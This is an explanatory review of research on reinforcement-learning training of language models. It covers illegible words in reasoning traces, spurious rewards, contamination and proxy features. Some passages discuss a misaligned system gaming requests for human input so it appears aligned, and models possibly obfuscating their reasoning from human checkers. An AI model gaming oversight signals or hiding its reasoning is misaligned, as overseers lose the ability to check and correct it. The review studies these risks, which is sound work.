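Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a method from cryptography called proof of knowledge, in which someone demonstrates an ability by passing a test that people with the ability can pass and others are very unlikely to. An examiner's unexpected follow-up questions serve a similar purpose. Generative AI weakens such tests for people, because they can use it to pass without having the ability themselves. This may not be a problem when a judge tests the model itself, since the judge wants to measure the model's own ability.

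### Requests for human input as a signal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Spence's idea to the alignment of AI systems with human goals. A designer cannot directly see what a system has concluded about those goals. If people replace a system's preferred action with their own, the system loses more when its goals differ greatly from theirs. A system's willingness to ask for human input might therefore indicate how well aligned it is.

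They warn that simply counting requests would be easy to exploit. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and agrees with its designers about 95 of them. On each of the other five, it would lose 10 points by its own standards if they overruled it. It would therefore lose 50 points by asking about every decision, while a fully aligned system would lose nothing. But if the misaligned system asked only about the 95 decisions where it agrees with its designers, it would also lose nothing and would still consult people 95% of the time.

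Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a better design would consider which actions a system asks about as well as how often it asks. They describe their ideas about strategic systems as speculative. The signal also depends on the system weighing what it would lose if people overruled it. A policy that had only learned that requests earn reward would make them whether or not its goals matched its designers' goals.

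## Do the strange words in model reasoning do any work?

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning sometimes repeat a word many times in their written reasoning, or use words that don't fit the sentence, and still answer correctly. These parts make no sense to a reader, though the reasoning looks like a signal of how the model reached its answer. 1a3orn quotes a passage from OpenAI's o3 that starts with a thought about tests and turns into a string of words such as "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade".

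### How common the words are

According to 1a3orn, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often in its reasoning on a set of science puzzles as people do in ordinary text. A reader of o3's published transcripts counted 114 uses of the word, 100 of them in the same four-word phrase.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning, and legibility fell on harder questions.

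Newer models can use more strange words in their reasoning than older ones. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, reported that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of these words made sense in their sentences, but they were more frequent when the reasoning was looping.

Readers can work out what some of the odd words mean. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent during o3's reinforcement learning and increasingly referred to whatever was grading or observing the model. GPT-5 used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. Such words may contribute to the reasoning, even if ten repetitions of "disclaim" do not.

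### Six explanations

In October 2025, 1a3orn set out six possible causes and what each would predict:

| Explanation | How the words arise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | Words take on new meanings that make thinking more efficient | Removing them greatly reduces accuracy |
| Spandrels | The words happened to accompany good reasoning that earned a reward | Removing them reduces accuracy slightly or not at all |
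| Context refresh | Filler separates the model from a line of thought that has got stuck | Removing them reduces accuracy somewhat, or at least the chance of success in several attempts |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from people | They are more common where people are likely to check |
| Natural drift | Nothing keeps the model's language close to human language | Penalising them costs no accuracy |
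| Conflicting habits | Two learned procedures interfere with each other | They are more common on unusual questions |

The explanations also predict different patterns. If the strange words form a working language, their frequency should fall in a regular way with their rank, as it does in human languages. If they refresh the context, they should come in large blocks and be less common in models that can use tools, because a tool call is another way to get unstuck.

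1a3orn considers obfuscation implausible. If o3 used "marinade" to hide its thoughts, the word should be more common in puzzles about alignment, where a person might well read the reasoning. It was slightly less common there, at 6,943 times its ordinary frequency. The other causes could combine. A word might begin as a spandrel, spread because it happens to refresh the context, and later become useful in reasoning.

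### Why removal tests are ambiguous

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested whether the illegible text mattered by cutting off reasoning at a legibility threshold and having the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which the paper takes as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to performance.

A fall that large appears to favour a better language over spandrels, though the cut also removes any sound reasoning that the illegible stretches contain or lead to. In a comment on 1a3orn's post before the paper appeared, its author predicted that removing only the strange words would have a much smaller effect. The author suggested that the words carry no reasoning themselves but still help a little, perhaps by giving the model more forward passes in which to think.

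The author also pointed out that a model used to writing strange words has rarely seen its own reasoning without them. If removing them lowers accuracy, the words may have helped the model reason, or the unfamiliar text may have confused it. The same problem affected the test in which the loan model had to answer before reasoning.

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with its original reasoning and 70% after an experimenter deletes the strange words. The experimenter then restores them and deletes equally long stretches of ordinary text, chosen at random, and accuracy again falls to 70%. The strange words might contribute as much to accuracy as ordinary reasoning does, or both deletions might lower accuracy mainly because they leave text that the model would not have written.

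*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to run such a test. One deletes the chosen tokens and has the model write a new answer. The other prevents later tokens from attending to them, so the model cannot use them directly. This keeps every word in its original position, but the model was not trained with blocked attention either.

A better test would be to train one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another on the same reasoning without the strange words. Each copy would be familiar with the kind of text it writes, so a difference in accuracy would be stronger evidence of whether the words help.

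### Words that small models seem to ignore

In experiments published by February 2026, researchers deliberately tried to produce illegible reasoning. They used GRPO to train two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and varied the pressures on the text. Both models had already learned to reason from R1's output.

The most effective way to produce stray words was to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable text, several runs on school problems produced more and more stray words while accuracy rose or held steady. Runs at 1.3, or without the bonus, produced few or none. The reasoning between the stray words remained complete and readable, and the researchers concluded from reading it that the model had learned to ignore them. They did not test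 this by removing the words.

The same words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds. If the words had been selected purely by chance, they should have differed between runs, just as accidental reward should have given Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons different habits. Something in the starting model probably made these words likely to be selected.

Pressure for short answers did not produce a private language. When the researchers rewarded one model for staying close to 50 tokens, it learned to write exactly 50 and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When they reduced the target gradually in another run, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the remaining reasoning was generally readable. Larger models might learn to compress their reasoning with less damage.

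The researchers also reversed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training rewarded divergence. Some models solved the problem correctly in ordinary language, then added hundreds of punctuation marks. The altered objective rewarded these marks directly, so they were not spandrels. At a low sampling temperature, the models' output often stayed readable despite the same incentive.

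Shorthand in larger models does not always save tokens either. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers penalised long reasoning, abbreviated animal names in a logic puzzle, writing "Dg" for "Dog". But "Dg" takes two tokens and "Dog" takes one. Writing the names in full shortened one passage from 92 tokens to 89. The model was probably imitating human notes, in which fewer letters save effort.

### How gibberish survives training

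*CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, reports that gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became less common early in training. It could increase later, especially in long software-engineering tasks, when some rollouts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them.

Meta stopped the increase by rejecting any rollout that contained a token both rare in the vocabulary and very unlikely in its context. A token counted as very unlikely if its probability was below e^−2 divided by the vocabulary size of 128,256, or about one in 950,000. Meta had dropped the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, but a third of the training data came from the earlier fine-tuning examples, which would also have pulled the model's writing back towards its original style.

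*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports something similar in a smaller model. The gibberish came in brief episodes unrelated to the preceding text, and the text after them mostly continued as if they weren't there. The model's next-word predictions tended to be less certain before these episodes. In one case, any of the three most likely tokens would have continued the sentence sensibly. The report concludes that gibberish probably reinforces itself through successful rollouts.

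These observations fit the spandrel explanation, but they don't isolate the cause. As the earlier calculation showed, a word that doesn't affect reward doesn't become more likely on average by appearing in successful rollouts, although chance or shared parameters can still make it spread. Context refresh predicts fewer strange words when a model can use tools, and software-engineering tasks involve many tool calls, so Meta's observation is also some evidence against that explanation. However, these tasks are also long, which gives a model more opportunities to go wrong.

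### Text can help without meaning anything

Words that add no meaning may still affect a model's computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) inserts the same irrelevant tokens into every question, so they cannot carry information about any particular answer. Models can still perform better with them, and which tokens help varies from model to model. The extra tokens give a model more room to compute, but they also change the positions of other words and the pattern of attention, so the paper does not attribute the whole gain to extra computation. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) cites a related finding that removing commas significantly harms a model's understanding of a text.

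In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to test whether the meaning of reasoning steps matters. Some models learned from correct steps produced by a formal solver, and others learned from steps unrelated to the problem they accompanied. The two groups solved about the same proportion of problems, and the models trained on irrelevant steps did better on problems unlike those in training. Each model was trained on the kind of text it later wrote, so this design avoids the main weakness of removal tests. Further training with GRPO made solutions more accurate but did not make the steps more valid.

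Existing language models, however, depend heavily on what their reasoning says. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, gave five open models multiple-choice questions and replaced each model's own reasoning with other text of the same length. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with answering without any reasoning:

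| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Extra length alone therefore explains little of the benefit. The shuffled text retained some of it, probably because individual words can hint at an answer. The models were unfamiliar with the replacements, so the experiment may understate how useful they would be after training. That unfamiliarity could also explain why irrelevant steps worked for Valmeekam and colleagues but not here. Neither experiment tested "marinade" or similar words, but together they suggest that the value of a meaningless token depends on what the model has learned to do with it.

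### The causal importance of reasoning

If a model can reach its answer without its reasoning, strange words in that reasoning have little to contribute. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by stopping the text after each token and checking how likely the model then was to give its eventual answer. For reasoning of T tokens, the causal importance of reasoning is

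CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where pₖ is the probability of that answer after the first k tokens and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 throughout the second. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.53 in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero and the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began.

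Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them, and 18 finished below 0.1. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in CIR. The two rose together reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where its reasoning had ended up having little influence on its answers and was too vague for another model to follow, direct answers were about as accurate as answers given after reasoning. On the other tasks, the model was 18 percentage points more accurate when trained with reasoning. So the measure identified cases where the model could do without the text. Much of that text was grammatical, and a reader would have had no reason to think the model didn't need it.

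A little supervised training before RLVR raised CIR. On eight tasks where CIR had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model. CIR reached about 0.4 with 64 of these examples, whereas without them it fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during RLVR. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR without reducing accuracy.

The measure is a limited test of strange words because it covers the reasoning as a whole. A small model could also often solve the puzzles without writing much, whereas strange words are most common on hard questions. Finally, stopping the model early removes some of its reasoning, and the unfamiliar format that results may cause part of any change.

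### Drift or faulty training

In 2026, researchers argued about whether outcome rewards produce strange language by default. Those who think so point out that a reward for the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without first showing it examples of human-like reasoning, mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek rewarded consistent language in R1, the reasoning became more readable but performance fell slightly.

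*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) has a matching theorem, which states that constraining drift always lowers the expected reward. 1a3orn argues that such a drop means random drift can't be the whole explanation, since giving up a language that is merely different shouldn't reduce reward. But the drop doesn't prove that the new language is better for thinking. A penalty on drift could also lower reward by discouraging useful notes that happen to mix languages, as a bilingual mathematician's might.

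Their opponents blame the strange language on a poor starting point or a faulty training set-up. They note that many models more capable than o3, from several companies, reason in fairly ordinary English. If strange language helped, or followed inevitably from outcome rewards, these models should show more of it. The first group replies that the companies may have trained the reasoning to be readable without saying so. Outsiders usually cannot check this, and the first group can explain any readable model this way, so their theory is hard to refute.

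The evidence from R1 is also hard to explain for both sides. R1 scored almost as high for illegibility as R1-Zero (4.30 compared with 4.59), although DeepSeek had worked to make R1 readable. Yet people who had used R1 extensively said they found its reasoning mostly clear.

One of the researchers who had studied o3's reasoning later reported that the extreme repetitions came almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after the reinforcement learning for capabilities. Before that stage, o3's reasoning was much less degenerate. If so, the best-known strings of "disclaim" and "illusions" are poor evidence that rewarding correct answers creates spandrels or a more efficient language, because they did not come from the training that made o3 good at solving problems. The case for drift rests instead on words such as "watchers", whose meanings shifted during capabilities training.

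### Style inherited from earlier models

A model may also write strangely because it learned from a model that did. Developers often begin training with examples of an earlier model's reasoning. A habit copied this way can outlast whatever first produced it, as with ChatGPT's goblins.

Meta's coding model shows how the copying works. Its fine-tuning data included reasoning by R1 and rollouts from earlier versions of the model. Over three rounds, Meta trained a version with reinforcement learning, selected rollouts that had passed every hidden test without errors in tool use, and used them to fine-tune the next version from the same starting model. This filter removes habits that cause errors, but it can keep odd phrases that do no harm.

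Participants in the 2026 dispute suspected that GPT-5 shares o3's vocabulary because it learned from o3's reasoning, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Learning from an earlier model's reasoning could also preserve clear writing. Anthropic had reportedly stopped directly rewarding readable reasoning by the time of Claude 4.5, but it still fine-tuned its models on reasoning from earlier models that had been rewarded for readability. Some later Claude models were also accidentally rewarded by graders that could see their reasoning, so inheritance may not be the only reason Claude's reasoning is readable.

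A small change in formatting can disturb a reasoning style that a model learned in fine-tuning. Meta enclosed its model's reasoning in special markers during fine-tuning, then switched to plain-text tags for reinforcement learning. *CWM* reports that with the new tags, the model's responses were shorter and less predictable at first, but its final performance was significantly better. Meta's explanation is that the copied reasoning had given the model a good start but limited what it explored afterwards.

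## Does the reward teach the skill, or bring out what the model already had?

When a model becomes more accurate during RLVR, the reward may have taught it something new, or training may have brought out an ability it already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward matters by replacing the correct reward with ones that carry less information or none. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before training, it solved 49.4% of them.

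| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, gained little from the coin toss or got worse. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only when the reward was correct or nearly correct.

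Most of the weaker rewards still carry some information. The model's most common answer is often right. Shao and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer may be close to the right one, and so require mostly sound reasoning to reach. A reward for the box at least encourages the model to finish with an answer that a program can find. The coin toss carries no information, so the gain from it is the hardest to explain.

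### Why a random reward should teach nothing

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets 12 attempts right, and a coin toss decides whether each attempt earns a reward. On average, six right attempts and two wrong ones earn a reward, and the other six right attempts and two wrong ones don't. GRPO makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely, so on average the effects on right answers cancel, as they do for a tic that has no effect on the answer. The model therefore doesn't improve just because most of the rewarded attempts are right.

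Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. If each reward is independent of the question, the response and the earlier training, changing which answers count as correct would not change the probability of any possible course of training.

A single run can still change a model by chance. But Shao and colleagues rewarded attempts at random with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. With a probability of zero, every attempt earned the same reward and the model didn't change. Either something in the training procedure made helpful changes more likely, or this model was unusually easy to improve by accident.

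### A habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for each kind of answer, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That increase is roughly half of the actual gain.

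The model might have used code mainly on easier problems, so Shao and colleagues tested the effect of code directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy rose to 64.4% with no training, so writing code does improve this model's accuracy. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code use explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing "python", the reward for boxed answers stopped helping. The reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. Training might also have strengthened other habits, such as avoiding repetition. When rewarded for correct answers, the model used code more at first, then less as it became more accurate without it. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was learning from those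 rewards.

### How clipping favours what the model already does

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. Clipping keeps these updates from moving the policy too far from the version that produced the batch. With a threshold of 0.2, once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, a positive advantage stops raising it, and once it falls below 0.8 times that value, a negative advantage stops lowering it.

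When rewards are random, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average between these limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward pushes remain. Clipping therefore tends to return the token to its old probability.

However, the limits affect common and rare tokens differently:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Room to rise before clipping |
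|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | Unlimited, since no probability exceeds 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.004 |

Clipping can stop the common token's probability from falling but never from rising, and it holds the rare token's probability close to 0.02. Shao and colleagues suggest that, over many batches, this makes the model do more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, which helps. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code, so strengthening the habit would not help it.

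When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, or arranged the batches so that it could never apply, the use of code did not rise in the same way and accuracy did not reliably improve. A few runs without clipping still improved greatly, depending on the random seed. The original paper left the exact mechanism for later work. In their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and warn that gains from random rewards may not reflect better capabilities.

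In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with settings taken from Shao and colleagues and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction was too small to teach the model anything.

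The training runs are better evidence for this than the calculation, which compares the sizes of the unclipped part and the correction but not their average directions. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, but a much smaller correction could add up over many updates if it consistently favoured the same tokens.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its problems or answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first part of each problem. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the 100 problems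 and answered 2% correctly.

If a model has memorised the answers, training only has to make it recall them more often. To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. They conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards appear to work on MATH-500.

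The new problems are more recent than those in MATH-500, but they are also long calculations, while MATH-500 includes algebra, geometry and number theory. A habit that helps with one set may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in well-known problems are changed. A memorised answer would then be wrong, so the model must have learned something more general, such as a method.

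Part of the gain may instead come from the test format. The untrained Qwen model did much worse when Wu and colleagues put the questions in the official chat template, the layout used for conversations. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without the template.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for signs that the model is recalling memorised answers. It reports that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to memorised answers, and that this change depends on particular layers. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the tests are meant to show, because a question the model had learned to solve would also meet that condition.

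Memorised answers could explain what random rewards bring out, but not why random rewards would lead the model to use those answers more. Explaining that still requires clipping, chance or some other bias in training.

### Model strength and entropy

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards are more likely to help a model that is already strong on the training problems. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that right attempts should have received but did not. If n of 16 attempts are right, the average damage, before GRPO's scaling, is

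n(16 − n) / 16

This is 4 when eight attempts are right and 1.75 when 14 are. The standard deviation of the damage also falls, from 1 to about 0.66, which could explain why accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models.

The formula does not explain why accuracy should rise. If n of the 16 attempts are right, a correct reward would give them a total advantage of n(16 − n)/16. A random reward removes all of this advantage on average, so the average signal is zero for strong and weak models alike. A stronger model loses less because a correct reward would have given its right attempts a smaller total advantage.

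Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the effect also occurs outside Qwen's mathematics models. They trained a Llama model that had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Random rewards without clipping raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply around step 150. Its accuracy also rose with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, while two stronger models improved at first.

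They infer that contamination cannot explain the gains, because a Llama model benefited and a probably contaminated Qwen model did not. But they also say that the Llama model's base version and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The comparison therefore shows that contamination does not guarantee a gain, but it does not show that a gain can occur without contamination.

Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over its possible responses, and other researchers had suggested that training helps by lowering it. Lower entropy makes a policy favour its most likely answers even more, which helps only if those answers are right.

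### Two checkpoints given the same rewards

A stronger model also produces better rollouts, so ordinary training cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of its rollouts. Mao and colleagues separated the two effects using two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open model OLMo-2-7B. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training. The later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective collection that included task-focused text.

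Each checkpoint wrote responses to arithmetic word problems generated for the experiment. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, using identical random rewards. They repeated each combination 16 times.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
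| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both checkpoints were trained on the same wrong responses with the same accidental rewards, so the damage that Chen and colleagues describe cannot explain why the later checkpoint gained more. That damage could still help explain why both gained more from the later checkpoint's responses. Memorised answers cannot fully explain the gains either, because the problems were newly generated. Clipping remains a possible explanation, since the same limits could strengthen a useful habit in one checkpoint and a useless one in the other.

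The runs differ widely, which the averages don't show. With the earlier checkpoint's responses, the one run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the later checkpoint's average gain, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The last two rows are better evidence that the checkpoints respond differently, because no single run could account for a 13.7-point average.

In ordinary training, where each checkpoint learned from its own new responses, random rewards raised the later checkpoint's accuracy by 26.8 points on average. Four of its eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this 26.8-point gain, so random rewards did not become steadily more effective with more training. Correct rewards raised the earlier checkpoint's accuracy by 79.5 points on average, compared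 with 4.3 for random rewards.

Mao and colleagues also trained a slightly later checkpoint without giving it any real problems. They replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

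The instruction contained no arithmetic, so the model must already have had much of the ability it showed after training. Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes strengthen. They acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way to produce answers.

### Where the dispute stands

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that check answers. For errors that depend only on whether an answer is right, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

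J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

A reward set by a fair coin flip gives J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which predicts no learning on average. A reward that is wrong 40% of the time gives J = 0.2, so it still carries information. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500. With no rewards reversed, it reached 75.85%. When they reversed half, the model learned nothing.

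Success with a poor reward is therefore much less surprising than success with a random one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model's existing tendencies can override the prediction from J, but they leave the cause of the gains open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Oertell and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, object that the reported gains are due to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In their experiments, random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse.

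Some of these explanations concern different steps, so they can be combined. Clipping or chance could change which responses the model favours, and code, memorised answers or a familiar format could explain why that change helps. The evidence that the model already had the abilities is stronger than the evidence for any one way of bringing them out, because changing the prompt can raise accuracy without any training.

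### Controls for a claim about a training signal

Gupta and Joshi recommend three controls for studies of new training methods, each of which rules out a different mistake: comparing the method with random and format-only rewards, using more than one model family, and testing on benchmarks newer than the models.

A random-reward run keeps the model, problems and settings of the main experiment and changes only the reward. It shows how much the model can improve when the reward carries no information. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the gain from the correct reward was only 7.7 points larger than the gain from a random one. Researchers need several random-reward runs, because a single run may improve or collapse by luck. Even then, the runs do not show what caused the improvement, and training with the correct reward may have reached the same accuracy in a different way.

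Even if a correct reward works and a random one fails, the correct reward may not have taught a new skill. Suppose a model already uses a good method in 10% of its attempts and a bad one in the rest. A correct reward can make it use the good method every time, while a random reward doesn't favor either method.

Researchers can look for new skills by comparing the trained model with many attempts by the untrained one. Wu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the untrained model's accuracy by checking whether it solved each generated arithmetic problem at least once in 16 attempts. Training with correct rewards raised accuracy above that limit. This suggests that the model learned something, but the untrained model might solve more problems with more attempts. If it finds a solution in 1% of its attempts, that solution has only about a 15% chance of appearing in a set of 16.

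A format-only run rewards any answer in the required form, right or wrong. It shows how much a model can gain without having its answers checked, but not that the format caused the gain. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, this reward also increased the use of code, and the gain disappeared when they stopped rewarding answers that contained Python.

Researchers should also try better prompts before any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to the problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Measured from that higher accuracy, the 21.4-point gain from random rewards would be 2 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the model should at least outperform the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

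Testing several model families can show whether a result depends on one family's training. This is a serious concern because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. If the families respond differently, however, the comparison does not show which difference between them is the cause. Families that respond alike may still share a source of contamination, because developers often train one family on another's outputs.

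A model can't have memorized the exact questions and answers in a benchmark newer than itself, though it may have seen similar ones. On AIME 2025, a competition held after Shao and colleagues' models had finished their initial training, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The benchmark has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and its difficulty may have limited the gains. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards can raise accuracy even on newly generated problems, so researchers also need to test models trained with random and format-only rewards on the newer benchmark.

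## How can a proxy be told from a cause, and can training remove it?

To tell a causal feature from a proxy, researchers need to change one feature and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do with a photograph or a paragraph. Practical tests only approximate this, and each can mislead.

### Editing one feature at a time

A counterfactual pair shows whether a judge or a policy responds to a feature, provided the edit changed nothing else. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) points out that length and content vary together in ordinary answers, so shortening an answer usually removes some of its content. Kim, Oh and Lee had GPT-4o-mini change the length of answers by adding or deleting filler and repetition, then used a trained classifier to discard versions whose meaning had changed. The classifier kept about 473,000 of the 474,000 versions,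 so either the rewriting was very accurate or the classifier missed some changes in meaning.

Kim and colleagues then looked for preference flips. If a reward model scores a long answer above a short one, but scores it lower once it is shortened to the same length, length probably decided the original choice. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of its altered versions reversed the preference, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). The rate may be lower in ordinary data, because they had selected pairs whose preferred answer was the longer one.

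A flip can also occur because the two scores were nearly equal. If one answer leads by 0.1 and any rewriting moves a score by about 0.3 in either direction, many such pairs will flip regardless of any change in length. Rewriting answers without changing their length would show how often this happens.

Deleting a feature from an input can introduce a new cue. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a more complex image, and tested networks with the digit blacked out. They warn that a network might treat the empty space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

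### Scoring each group separately

Worst-group accuracy can test for a proxy without editing any examples. Researchers group the test examples by label and suspected proxy, then report the lowest group accuracy. Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this purpose, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures have a mismatched bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would be right for 95% of the training pictures but for none in the two mismatched groups.

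Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of this dataset, then tested them on ordinary backgrounds and on plain grey ones:

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
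| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A low worst-group score does not prove that a network learned a shortcut from its training set. The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned from those pictures to associate water with water birds, yet its worst-group score was little better than that of the network trained with the 95% association. It may have learned about backgrounds from ImageNet, on which all four networks had already trained, or the unfamiliar scenery may have disrupted its predictions. A high score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because it covers only the groups that someone thought to define.

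Researchers can also test a system in a new environment, such as another hospital, without first identifying a proxy. The test works only if the proxy's association with the label breaks there and the causal feature still predicts the label. If the association survives, as it might with chest tubes, the test won't reveal the shortcut. If patients or equipment differ in other ways, accuracy may fall even if the system uses no shortcut.

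### Comparing rewards with and without a feature

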